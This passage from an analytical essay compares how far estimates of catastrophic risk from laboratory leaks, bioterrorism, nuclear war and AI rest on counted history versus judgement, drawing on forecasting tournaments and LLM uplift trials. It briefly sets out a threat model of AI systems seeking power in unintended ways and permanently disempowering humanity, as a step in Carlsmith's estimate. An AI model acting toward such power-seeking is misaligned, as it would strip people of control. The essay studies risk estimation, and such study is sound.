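Human error is another common cause of failure. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) objects that Fouchier's account of his laboratory focuses on its mechanical systems, although human error causes a high share of reported incidents. Better equipment may not prevent those errors.

Fouchier has a reasonable case that the American average does not describe his laboratory. His staff work through gloves fitted to airtight boxes, and he reports no infections during a decade of such research. Lipsitch and Inglesby also list reasons why their estimate may be too high, including extra containment, vaccination and the possibility that a virus spreading between animals would not spread between people. When *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (Klotz, 2015) used figures much closer to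 theirs, Fouchier replied that Klotz had not justified how to adjust the numbers for the safeguards. He called that adjustment "the key challenge in this debate".

Even if Fouchier is right about his own laboratory, his figure can't be used as an estimate of λ_A. Suppose 99 laboratories are as safe as he thinks his is, and one has the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated. Nearly all the danger would then come from that one laboratory. To estimate the world total, we therefore need to know how safe the worst laboratories are, and those are probably the least likely to publish their records.

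### Deliberate release

The record of biological attacks is even thinner. Manheim and Lewis describe evidence that Rhodesia's government spread anthrax during the country's war in the late 1970s, and they mention allegations against a few other states. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and failed, despite having far more money than most terrorist groups. Letters containing anthrax, posted in the United States in 2001, infected 22 people and killed five. American investigators blamed a scientist in the US biodefence programme. None of these attacks used a pathogen that could have caused a pandemic.

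A simple model shows why this history is a weak guide to the future:

λ_D = M × a × s

The expected number of successful attacks a year is M × a × s, where M is the number of people able to start a pandemic, a is the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If an average of 1,000 people had the ability over the past 50 years and none of them started a pandemic, that is 50,000 person-years without a successful attack, so the 95% upper limit on a × s is 3 in 50,000. If M stays at 1,000, the hazard could be as high as 6% a year. If M rises to 10,000, the same record rules out very little, because there could be as many as 0.6 successful attacks a year, which is a 45% chance of at least one.

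Multiplying by ten assumes that the new people resemble the old ones. Until now, most people with the necessary skills have probably been trained scientists whose employers and colleagues had some chance of noticing a problem. If technology gives the same ability to people outside scientific institutions, a larger share of them might want to cause harm. They might also be less competent, which would lower s. Past attacks can't settle either point, because almost nobody in the new group could have carried one out.

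Manheim and Lewis worry more about insiders. Since the only fatal bioterrorist attack they record used a pathogen from a state programme, they suggest that training many scientists to handle such pathogens may create more danger than it prevents. Secrecy makes it hard to judge either theory. Aum Shinrikyo's biological work came to light only because police investigated the cult's later chemical attack.

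### Forecasts about artificial intelligence

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, could increase M by helping people with little training. To estimate the effect, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 (*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 2025).

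The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic of this size at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if LLMs gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. This fivefold increase is a judgement, since no epidemic of this kind has ever occurred, and it applies only to human-caused epidemics. If natural epidemics of that size occurred at 3% a year, the total would rise from 3.3% to 4.5%, a factor of less than 1.4.

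The baseline is also a judgement, and is lower than the 1% a year that the half-event convention gives for 50 years without a research-caused pandemic. A constant rate of 0.3% a year gives an 86% chance of no such pandemic in those 50 years, so it fits the record well if neither COVID-19 nor the 1977 influenza counts as research-caused. If research did cause COVID-19, that rate gave about a 14% chance of at least one such pandemic in the period.

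*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested one part of the argument directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from LLMs available in mid-2025. Of those with LLM help, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were nearly equal in size, that is about four people compared with five.

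This result is evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Because there were so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. If LLMs had doubled the success rate, a trial this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also collected predictions before and after people saw the trial's results. Its paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (2026) reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their forecasts moved closer together. They also predicted that if a future trial found that LLMs made novices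 five times as successful, the chance of an outbreak would only double. That is plausible if laboratory skill is just one of several obstacles, since an attacker would also need intent, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

Models have improved since the trial, though unevenly. Leading LLMs now score well above expert virologists on a written test of virology problems, which was one of the conditions in the 2025 forecasts. On a test of fixing laboratory protocols, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% in 2026, compared with 54% for experts. Such scores are hard to translate into risk because, as Hong and colleagues explain, written tests don't measure hands-on skill, or whether a novice can get useful answers from a model and apply them over weeks of work. The newer scores are a reason not to treat the trial's result as current, but they can't show how many more novices would succeed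 if someone repeated the trial with a 2026 model.

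## How far apart are forecasters who share the same history?

In 2024 the median nuclear expert in a large survey thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 was five times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Both groups knew that no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and both could read about the near misses. If that record were decisive, people who knew it well should give similar answers, so the gap is a rough measure of how much the record leaves to judgement.

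It is only a rough measure, because people may agree for bad reasons. They may have copied one another or relied on the same source, as Hellman, Lundgren and Graves all relied on Kennedy's remark about the odds of war. Suppose person i's forecast is

fᵢ = λ × b × uᵢ

where λ is the true hazard, b is an error that everyone shares, and uᵢ is that person's own departure from the group. Comparing forecasts shows only how much the uᵢ vary. If everyone trusts a source that overstates the hazard threefold, b is 3, and they can agree perfectly while all being wrong.

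People may also disagree because some of them are bad at forecasting or don't understand the question. That makes the uᵢ vary more even when the evidence is clear, so a wide spread doesn't prove that the record is uninformative.

### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

The 2024 figures come from Williams, Karger and colleagues' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), a joint study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. To qualify as experts, participants needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree.

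| Group | People | Median | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Forecasters within each group disagreed more than one would expect from the two expert medians. The 75th-percentile forecast is 18.5 times the 25th-percentile forecast among the experts, and about 15 times among the superforecasters.

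The absence of such a catastrophe since 1945 does little to settle this. If the hazard is constant, a 5% forecast implies a risk of about 0.24% a year, which gives an 82% chance of getting through the 79 years before the survey without one. For a 1% forecast, the chance is 96%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only forecasts above about 55%.

Adding half an event to the 79 quiet years gives a rate of 0.63% a year, or a 12% chance by 2045. An analyst would have to multiply the rate by about 0.4 to match the experts' median, and by about 0.08 to match the superforecasters' median.

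Participants with low forecasts pointed to the absence of nuclear use since 1945, the strength of deterrence, better safety mechanisms and leaders' wish to survive. Some also argued that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at major cities, which is a reason to expect fewer catastrophes than nuclear wars. Those with high forecasts cited tensions between nuclear powers, proliferation, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. They also worried that disinformation or a misunderstanding could escalate a conflict.

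Williams and colleagues also asked how the forecasts would change if particular events happened by 2030. The answers are adjustment factors for conditions that may or may not arise:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, experts | Chance, superforecasters | Factor, experts | Factor, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 deaths in a year in fighting between Russia and the US | 5% | 1.8% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
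| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Over 500 deaths in a year in fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 6.5% | 1.4 | 1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test | 1% | 0.5% | 4 | 6.7 |

The groups' median factors are fairly close, although their starting forecasts differ fivefold. They also gave similar answers about a package of six policies, which included a crisis communications network for all nuclear states and reviews of safeguards against accidental use. The median expert thought the package would cut the risk by half, and the median superforecaster thought by 42%. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about the level of risk, which is what a count of past wars would have to supply.

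Individuals differed much more than the medians. For fighting between Russia and the United States, the middle half of the experts gave factors from 1.5 to 11.8. After an accidental detonation, about half of the experts would raise their forecasts, but roughly 15% of all participants would lower them, because the accident might frighten governments into reducing the danger.

These forecasts depend heavily on predictions about politics. Someone who held both median expert views on Taiwan would place about 58% of the total risk (0.25 × 2.3) in futures where China invades by 2030. If 2030 arrived without an invasion, that person should cut the forecast by more than 40%, even though the count of past nuclear catastrophes would still be zero.

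### One tournament, several hazards

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. It ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts may not represent current opinion.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 2.13% chance of one caused by AI. The median nuclear expert gave 8% for nuclear weapons, and the median AI expert gave 12% for AI.

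The institute asked about pathogens in a separate, later survey because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Hadshar, who wrote about the AI results with the institute, reports superforecaster medians of 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones, or 1.8% together. The 1% for natural pathogens is equivalent to about 0.013% a year, which is between the estimates for a pandemic of this size from Madhav and colleagues' simulation (less than 0.01%) and Marani and colleagues' curve (about 0.03%).

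The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons and about 0.012% from pathogens, with engineered pathogens accounting for 0.01%. The nuclear experts gave 0.55% for extinction from nuclear weapons, and the AI experts gave 3% for extinction from AI.

In their written arguments, the teams drew different base rates from the same nuclear record because they counted different events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most common answer was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Other forecasters counted every hostile use of nuclear weapons and got one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they treated the two bombings as one. Others excluded the Second World War as an exception and also got zero. One team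 wrote that these choices could change the estimate by "an order of magnitude, or even more".

Forecasters who started at zero did not agree on how to get a positive probability. Some used the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper limit. For 77 years without an event, that limit is six times the half-event estimate. Others built scenarios, most often Russian nuclear use after a defeat in Ukraine, or multiplied the number of near misses by a chance of escalation. Some thought 2022 was an unusually dangerous time, while others accused them of giving too much weight to recent news.

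Much of the disagreement about extinction was about what would happen after a war. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one. Many also pointed out that people live in remote places that nobody would target. Teams made the same argument about AI, adding that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill isolated groups.

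Forecasters had no past AI catastrophes to count, so they debated how one could happen. Hadshar lists disputes over whether advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would have the means and the incentive to kill people, and whether people would give it control of critical systems. Different expectations about when AI would arrive explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, both groups gave forecasts on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that can replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

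### Persuasion and copying

Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but four months of discussion did not bring the two sides together. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views once there was little risk of an embarrassing result. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from bias, but two careful people with different starting assumptions could also discuss the same weak evidence for months without changing their views much.

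The tournament also put some pressure on participants to agree. On distant questions, it rewarded them for predicting what the others would forecast, because the outcome would not be known for decades. The five AI experts who did this best (the top fifth) gave a median forecast of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. They might be better judges of the risk, or just more familiar with the majority view. Hadshar similarly warns that superforecasters are a fairly small group who have discussed forecasts with one another a great deal.

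### Forecasting in a crisis

Base rates seem least useful when current conditions look unlike most of the past. In October 2022, as Russia was losing ground in Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon there within a year. One of its forecasters felt uncomfortable because the usual technique of carefully choosing base rates was "less applicable". Another thought superforecasters had failed to predict the invasion partly because they relied too much on certain base rates, and she or he did not want to repeat the mistake.

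Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in that year, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, which gave an 84% chance that it would not. In the same month, superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people anywhere by 2024 at 1.5%. Part of the gap comes from differences between the questions, since a demonstration blast over the Black Sea could have counted for Samotsvety's but not for the tournament's.

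The wording of a question can also change a single group's answers. Samotsvety estimated the chance of a nuclear attack on London by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, each within about a month of the last, and got 0.02%. When asked directly about an attack in October, the same forecasters gave 0.065%. The direct estimate should have been lower because it covered a shorter period. A threefold difference between forecasts of very unlikely events may therefore be little more than noise.

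Nuño Sempere, who wrote Samotsvety's update, also regretted not deferring more to a former senior American official who had estimated a 20% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by the end of the year. Deferring may have been sensible, but agreement reached that way adds no independent evidence.

*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025), a pilot study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think tank, was designed to prevent this kind of copying. In the study, 36 people, including nuclear experts and skilled forecasters, took part in three workshops on invented crises set in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and involved the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China. Participants discussed how each crisis might escalate but did not reveal their probabilities to one another.

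Participants estimated the chance of escalation at each of several steps, ending with a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, their estimates for that final outcome differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Differences this large can arise because the chances of each step are multiplied together. If each of five steps has a 10% chance, the chance of all five is 1 in 100,000. If each has a 1% chance, it is 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. Kwong and colleagues accept that the very smallest estimates probably all mean that the participant considered the attack practically impossible.

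Participants also disagreed about how a war would escalate. On average, each person's estimates implied a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out nuclear war would follow one sequence of steps, but the group named five to eight sequences for each crisis. Expertise was unrelated to how likely participants thought escalation was. Kwong and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to real disagreement, though some of it may reflect inexperience, because a few participants struggled with conditional probabilities throughout.

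### Has anyone tested these adjustments?

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within one to six months. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn that feedback on existential risks is slow and that good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Waiting until 2045 might not help much, because if no nuclear catastrophe happens by then, the superforecasters' 1% forecast will have fitted the outcome only slightly better than the experts' 5%, by a ratio of 99 to 95.

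Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from two small groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to borders and successful secessions.

The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. On nuclear proliferation, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders and secession, specialists had no advantage, averaging 0.097 against 0.092 for non-specialists.

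The proliferation specialists also beat a forecast that gave every country the same probability, even though that probability was the true frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known beforehand. They did better because they could tell likely proliferators, such as Pakistan and North Korea, from unlikely ones. This shows skill at adjusting a base rate, but it depends on having many countries to compare. A forecaster estimating the chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity has no similar set of cases.

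In 1997 the same people also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat. Their average forecasts were:

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists scored better over the first 25 years because no nuclear weapons were used. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts for imaginary histories and found that the specialists would have scored worse if there had been a nuclear war in that time. The result depends on a single outcome, so it can't show that the specialists judged the hazard better.

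The specialists' forecasts are more consistent across time periods. A constant hazard that gives 5% in ten years gives 12% in 25 years and 40% in a century, close to their answers. If the hazard implied by the others' ten-year forecast stayed constant, it would give 75% in a century, far above their 42%. The others may have expected the danger to decline, or may not have thought carefully about the longer period. The average forecast of people who assume very different hazards would also grow more slowly over time than this calculation suggests.

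Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The groups were small, the forecasters worked quickly, and they could choose only multiples of 10%, so nearly two-thirds of their answers on proliferation and borders were zero. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly enough to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

The 2022 tournament provides a more recent test over shorter periods. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the existing trend, though taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably.

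Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, while domain experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' 2022 expectations about when powerful AI would arrive, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such AI would cause a catastrophe. Across the tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so these results are little help in choosing between the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% and the AI experts' 12%.

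### Comparing the gaps

The last column of this table is the expert median divided by the superforecaster median. All rows come from the 2022 tournament except the one for 10 million deaths, which comes from the 2024 survey.

| Hazard and threshold | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people, by 2030 | 4.5% | 4% | 1.1 |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million, by 2045 | 5% | 1% | 5 |
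| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Nuclear extinction, by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each, by 2030 | About 2 | About 2 | About 1 |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

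The groups nearly agree about events similar to those in the historical record, such as a nuclear attack that kills thousands or an epidemic that kills tens of thousands. They disagree much more about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from AI than from nuclear weapons. The gap between their forecasts of extinction, which has no precedent from either cause, is almost the same for AI as for nuclear weapons.

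The ratios are only roughly comparable because the rows cover different events, periods and people. Just four nuclear experts answered the first question and 13 answered the one about a tenth of humanity, while 30 AI experts answered the one about an AI catastrophe.

Even the superforecasters' nuclear forecasts are inconsistent across the two studies. In 2022, their median for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1.83%, or about 0.065% a year. In 2024, a smaller group gave 1% for at least 10 million deaths by 2045, or about 0.048% a year. The second event has a much lower death threshold, so its yearly chance should be higher. The groups may have had different members, opinions may have changed, or the difference may be noise.

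## Do the adjustments make these estimates as dependent on judgement as AI estimates?

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about extinction from nuclear war nearly as much as about extinction from AI, even though nuclear weapons have an eighty-year record and powerful AI has almost none. Many writers still treat the two kinds of estimate as fundamentally different. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, contrasts AI estimates with assessments that can draw on historical data.

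Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only with an inductive estimate based on past observations, a deductive estimate based on a reliable model of how something works, or a subjective estimate based on the forecaster's own judgement. They argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI. Other writers have suggested basing estimates on past cases such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also think nobody has a good enough theory of technological progress and governance to deduce an answer, so forecasters have only guesses that vary by orders of magnitude.

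Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for extinction caused by an asteroid. People have observed thousands of small impacts, so scientists can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Scientists can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky for long enough to ruin world agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor say this method works only because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event, and does not carry over to other extinction risks.

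Their essay doesn't assess estimates of nuclear war or pandemics. But extinction from either would depend on human decisions and has no precedent, so their argument seems to count against those estimates too. They accept that AI's lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". They describe a spectrum that runs from coin tosses through car accidents to political events, such as a country leaving the euro, with AI extinction further along. The spectrum clearly separates AI extinction from car accidents, but not from nuclear extinction.

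The same is true of their argument about track records. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, we would need about 100 million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier score. This calculation isn't specific to AI, so a track record also can't show whether someone's 1% estimate for nuclear extinction should have been 0.001%.

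### Three views of the contrast

One view is that these estimates still depend less on judgement than AI estimates do, because counted events limit how far an adjustment can reasonably go. The 77 years without a nuclear war since 1949 put a 95% upper limit of 3.9% a year on a constant hazard. Someone who claims the hazard is now 20% a year has to explain why it is about five times that limit. The limit is loose, since 3.9% a year still means a 32% chance of nuclear war within a decade. But AI estimates have no such limit. Few if any AI systems capable of causing a global catastrophe have existed for long, so analysts have almost no years of exposure to count.

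Others could reply that these estimates depend on judgement as much as AI estimates do, because adjusting a base rate takes the same kind of reasoning as estimating AI risk. With the same count of zero, an analyst gets 0.65%, 1.4% or 10% a year by starting the record in 1949, 1991 or 2022. To defend 2022, the analyst has to argue about deterrence, arms control and Russian intentions. These are arguments about how a catastrophe might happen, as are arguments about whether people could control a powerful AI.

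This reply is weaker when the adjustment follows from a measured quantity. An analyst who knows that the number of laboratories has doubled can adjust for that without knowing how dangerous any of them is. For nuclear war, no measured quantity determines the adjustment factor. Anyone who says that the danger has tripled since the Cold War is relying on a theory of what causes nuclear wars.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, and their findings give some support to both views. In 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, the estimates relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to models, data or analytical arguments. Yet Beard et al. rated surveys of expert opinion "Medium" for rigour and simple extrapolation from historical data "Low", because people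 who approach the same data differently can get very different probabilities. They gave their top rating to adaptations of large scientific models, which researchers had used for pandemics, climate change and asteroids but not for AI. These ratings are informal and predate most of the current work on AI risk.

On a third view, the difference is one of degree. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues this using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. People who manage risks often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative assessments, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason not to ignore AI estimates, but a difference of degree could be a factor of two or a million. To find out which, we have to see how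 much particular estimates change when we vary the inputs that rest on judgement.

### An audit of four estimates

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains a well-known AI estimate built from conditional steps. He multiplied six probabilities to get the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070:

P = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

The factors are the chances that:

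- people will be able to build AI systems that plan, act strategically and outperform humans at important tasks;
- people will have strong incentives to build and use them;
- safe versions will be much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use;
- some of these systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage;
- this will leave nearly all of humanity permanently without power;
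- that outcome will amount to an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith wrote before the release of ChatGPT and later raised his total to more than 10%, so his original figures are useful as an example of the method rather than as a current forecast.

The table compares his inputs with those of three estimates from earlier sections. A modelled input comes from a fitted curve or a simulation.

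| Estimate | Counted | Modelled | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman: full-scale nuclear war after a Cuban crisis | One crisis in 50 years | None | That the crisis rate still holds, chance of first use, chance of full-scale war |
| Marani and colleagues: 1918-scale epidemic | Epidemics from 2000 to 2019 | Distribution of intensities | That old intensities still apply, that old and new counts are comparable |
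| Lipsitch and Inglesby: pandemic from one laboratory | Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | Chance that an infection starts a pandemic | How far a particular laboratory differs from the average |
| Carlsmith: AI catastrophe | None | None | All six steps |

We can then leave the counts alone and change the other inputs to values that someone has defended or could reasonably defend.

| Estimate | Low | High | High divided by low |
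|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, per year | 0.002% | 0.5% | 250 |
| 1918-scale epidemic, per year | 0.07% | 0.43% | 6 |
| Pandemic from one laboratory, per year | About 1 in 2.4 billion | 0.12% | About 3 million |
| AI catastrophe by 2070 | 0.00002% | 77% | About 4 million |

The low nuclear figure uses Bundy's 1% for the chance of first use, and the high one uses Hellman's 50%. For epidemics, the low figure assumes that modern medicine has halved every epidemic's intensity, and the high one comes from the stationary fit to the whole record. The low laboratory figure applies all of Fouchier's safeguards but not the two adjustments that he took from counts, and the high one is Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate. For AI, the figures are the lowest and highest totals from about a dozen reviewers of Carlsmith's report.

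The epidemic estimate changes least, because most of it comes from a long record of epidemics and their death tolls. The laboratory estimate starts from counted infections, but it changes almost as much as the AI estimate because the analyst then multiplies the count by several large factors that nobody has measured. Beard and colleagues use the same dispute to argue that a clear method need not be objective. Fouchier's safeguards can fail together, but even if one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the range is still about 60,000-fold.

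These ranges also depend on who took part. Hellman chose most of his range himself, while Carlsmith's reviewers included people with very different opinions about AI. A fairer comparison applies equal disagreement to each judged step, for example by multiplying or dividing its odds by three, which changes a 40% probability to 67% or 18%. If we start with 30% for both of Hellman's judged probabilities, his estimate ranges from 0.03% to 0.63% a year, a 20-fold range. Carlsmith's ranges from 0.24% to 29%, a 120-fold range. Carlsmith's estimate varies more because it has six judged steps and Hellman's has two.

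But this calculation moves every step in the same direction. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying ranges like this overstates the uncertainty, because several extreme values are unlikely to occur together. If the errors in different steps are independent, they partly cancel out, and the ranges shrink to about 8-fold for Hellman and 9-fold for Carlsmith. Carlsmith's AI estimate is much more fragile than Hellman's only if people who are too pessimistic about one step tend to be too pessimistic about the others.

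*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites research by Field that found two camps among AI experts. One sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that they can't. Someone who holds either view would probably lean the same way at every step of an estimate. Experts' overall figures for AI catastrophe range from 0%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, for the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy.

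Counted inputs can also be imprecise. One Cuban crisis in 50 years is compatible with crisis rates that differ about 220-fold, while Hellman's figures for his two judged steps produce only a 25-fold range. But statisticians can calculate how uncertain a count is, and that uncertainty shrinks predictably as the record grows. Nobody has a similar rule for calculating the uncertainty in the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use, or that a powerful AI escapes human control.

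### From one nuclear attack to extinction

The audit compares estimates for different kinds of disaster. Hellman's is for a full-scale war, Marani and colleagues' is for an epidemic like that of 1918, and Carlsmith's is for an existential catastrophe, which humanity might survive in a powerless state. Baum's *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020), a reply to Beard and colleagues, finds that the probability of a catastrophe is tied to its severity, so analysts have to account for severity when calculating the probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a single probability of extinction is informative only if its time horizon, assumptions and endpoint are clear.

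This matters more as the figures spread. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how odds of 10%, 20% or more for an AI catastrophe had reached millions of people. A figure like that might refer to extinction over a century, while the 1.2% yearly base rate for nuclear war refers to any nuclear war in a single year. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that one danger is ten times the other.

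Nuclear weapons have killed people in war, and a pandemic on the scale of 1918 has happened within the past 126 years. For events of this size, the historical record supplies a starting figure and some limits on it. The record is less help with disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, because no war has done so since nuclear weapons were invented and no epidemic has come close since 1600. It contains no cases of human extinction.

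The table shows how much this matters for two pandemic methods. It starts with published figures for the 1918 level and extends both methods to worse events. The last row extends Marani and colleagues' curve and the final part of Madhav and colleagues' simulated results in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Neither team published a figure for that row.

| Pandemic that kills, over three years on the curve | Marani and colleagues' curve, per year | Madhav and colleagues' simulation, per year | Larger divided by smaller |
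|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% of humanity, as in 1918 | 0.11% | About 0.4% | 4 |
| 10% of humanity | 0.03% | 0.008% | 4 |
| Everyone | 0.006% | 0.0001% | About 70 |

The disagreement is about fourfold for a pandemic like one that has happened, and about seventyfold for extinction. The last row also assumes that the same curve applies to a disease that kills even people on isolated islands and in Antarctic bases. There are good reasons to doubt this, since a pathogen that kills quickly may run out of people to infect, and governments and individuals would try very hard to avoid it. These arguments about mechanism are untested, but anyone who wants a figure for extinction has to rely on them.

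Estimates of nuclear extinction need similar arguments. In Hellman's chain, adding the step from first use to full-scale war widens the estimate's range from fivefold to 25-fold. To put a probability on extinction, an analyst also has to estimate how much smoke the fires would produce, how badly crops would fail and whether any group of survivors could last. In *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) conclude that the link between events such as nuclear near misses and human extinction can't be determined precisely, so any estimate of it has to be partly subjective.

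The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how people judge the final step, from catastrophe to extinction. Dividing each group's median for nuclear extinction by its median for a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity gives about 1 in 54 for superforecasters and 1 in 15 for nuclear experts. The same calculation for AI gives about 1 in 6 for superforecasters and 1 in 4 for AI experts. Beard and colleagues caution that combining medians can give a different answer from the one the group would give directly. Still, superforecasters and experts seem to disagree more about whether a nuclear catastrophe would lead to extinction than about whether an AI catastrophe would. Their disagreement about AI is mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen.

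Nuclear and pandemic estimates therefore depend less on judgement than AI estimates do, but the size of the difference varies with the event. It is large for a single nuclear attack or a pandemic like that of 1918, because both have happened and AI has caused no comparable disaster. It is much smaller for the death of a tenth of humanity. Human extinction has never happened, so people who estimate that risk from nuclear war or pandemics must also reason without a precedent, although they know more about how the disaster would begin.

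### Can AI borrow a reference class?

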